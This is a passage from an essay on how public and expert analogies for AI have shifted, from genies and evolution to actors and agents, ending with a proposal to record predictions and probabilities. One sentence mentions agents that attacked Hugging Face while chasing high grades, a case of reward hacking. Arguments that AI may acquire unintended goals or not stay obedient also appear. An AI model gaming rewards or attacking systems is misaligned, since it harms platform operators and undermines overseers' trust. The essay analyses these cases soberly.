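To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The researchers scored warmth and competence by comparing each answer with lists of words. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. Those two percentages are hard to interpret because the scores run from −1 to 1, and a small change from a score near zero can be a large percentage.

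The fall in competence is surprising, because AI models improved a lot in those months. But the score drops when more people compare AI to a friend and fewer compare it to a computer, because "friend" suggests competence less strongly, so the fall may not mean that people thought less of AI. The researchers also surveyed different people each month and draw no conclusions about causes, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind after using a better chatbot.

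The same metaphor can also support different inferences. Wiener mentioned a genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, but people in the survey who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of its impressive powers.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, describes a different change in *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a post on her blog Making Science Public. She saw a move from magical and helpful metaphors, such as oracles and assistants, to critical ones, such as snake oil and a funhouse mirror. But she was comparing two lists gathered in different ways. For the 2024 list, described in her post *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors*, she asked ChatGPT and Claude for metaphors, had Claude sort them, and added some from a search of social media. The 2025 list came from academic papers. Scholars are more critical than chatbots, so the lists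 would probably have differed even if nobody had changed their metaphors. Nerlich herself says that the people making the metaphors had changed and that her first method wasn't systematic.

She later noticed signs of a more informed optimism. Some people have even turned Wiener's fable around and call AI "the apprentice's sorcerer".

### Evidence, audience or a new kind of system

The leading analogies changed largely because new kinds of AI appeared. The analogy to literal-minded magic suits a program that maximizes a score, evolution suits a trained network, an actor suits a language model, and an employee suits an agent. If this explanation is right, an old analogy should become useful again when new systems resemble the ones it suited. That seems to have happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which pursued high grades much as the boat pursued points.

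The choice of analogy also depends on the audience. In early 2026, Amodei used the analogy of a country of geniuses when writing for the general public, while researchers at his company used analogies with actors and authors when writing for other researchers. Evidence about the models can't explain the difference, because both were discussing much the same models. Companies' descriptions of their products may also influence the public. *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) points out that ChatGPT's own description has changed, and proposes using dated records to find out whether companies or users adopt a metaphor first.

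New evidence has changed some details, but it is hard to find anyone prominent who dropped a favorite analogy because of a test result. Kapoor and Narayanan revised particular expectations after the hacking incidents but kept their overall picture. Marks and colleagues cite particular observations against the shoggoth analogy, but the comparison with actors goes back to 2022, before most of the evidence for it existed.

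### Whether the conclusion survives every change

People have used analogies to genies, evolution, shoggoths and rogue agents to argue that advanced AI is dangerous. Critics such as Collier suspect that some of them keep the same conclusion and find a new argument whenever AI turns out differently than they expected.

Skeptics are open to the same charge. Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot" in 2021, still argues that the term "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). She objects partly because the label suggests a single technology that can do many unrelated things, but this objection is weaker now that one model can translate, describe pictures and write code.

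The best reply to the charge is that different analogies always supported different steps of the argument. Wiener's paper is good evidence for this, because he already used a separate comparison for each of several steps. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how closely the paper matches the forum's later discussions of AI risk.

| Step of the argument | Wiener's comparison in 1960 | A later one |
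|---|---|---|
| the machine pursues the wrong thing | a wish that goes wrong | human evolution |
| people can't tell what it is doing | a patient who can't feel where his limbs are | an unseen actress |
| people react too slowly | the sorcerer's apprentice | Treebeard |
| an intelligent machine won't stay obedient | a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman | a grown chimpanzee |

The reply works less well for the first row. Wishes go wrong because they are granted literally, whereas under the evolution argument an AI may understand what people want and not care. Some advocates made this distinction early, as Rob Bensinger did in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, long before chatbots could understand much. Still, anyone who had counted misunderstanding as a reason to worry should have become less worried when chatbots turned out to understand requests.

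Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give an AI the wrong objective with probability 0.6, and that training independently instills some other goal with probability 0.5. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If chatbots' understanding lowers the probability of a wrong objective to 0.2, the combined probability falls to 0.6. To keep it at 0.8, someone would have to raise their estimate that training instills another goal to 0.75, and critics could fairly ask what evidence justified the increase.

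Amodei similarly criticized the idea that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" as a hidden assumption. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that it is "a carefully argued conclusion". If it is, its defenders should be able to say which of its premises the behavior of current models supports or weakens.

### A record that would tell these apart

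People could settle some of this by writing down, before each new generation of AI, which analogy they rely on, which step of their argument it supports, what it predicts, and how probable they think the conclusion is.

| If analogies change because of | the record should contain |
|---|---|
| new evidence | a failed prediction before each change, and a new probability after it |
| a new audience | different analogies for the same system, depending on who is listening |
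| a new kind of system | old analogies still in use for old kinds of system |
| loyalty to a conclusion | a new analogy after each surprise, and a probability that hardly moves |

The probabilities also have to be consistent. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to advanced AI being dangerous and 0.75 to the next model misbehaving in a test. If misbehavior would raise their probability of danger to 0.7, good behavior has to lower it to 0.3, because the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must equal 0.6. They can't count misbehavior as evidence of danger while treating good behavior as no evidence either way.

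The coin toss would make a good entry. Someone who thinks the model is only an actor should expect the assistant's preferences to have little effect on the user's text, even in more capable models. Someone who thinks there is a shoggoth behind the mask should expect more signs of goals in text outside the assistant's turns, including some goals that differ from the assistant's. Both could write down their probabilities before anyone runs the test on the next model.
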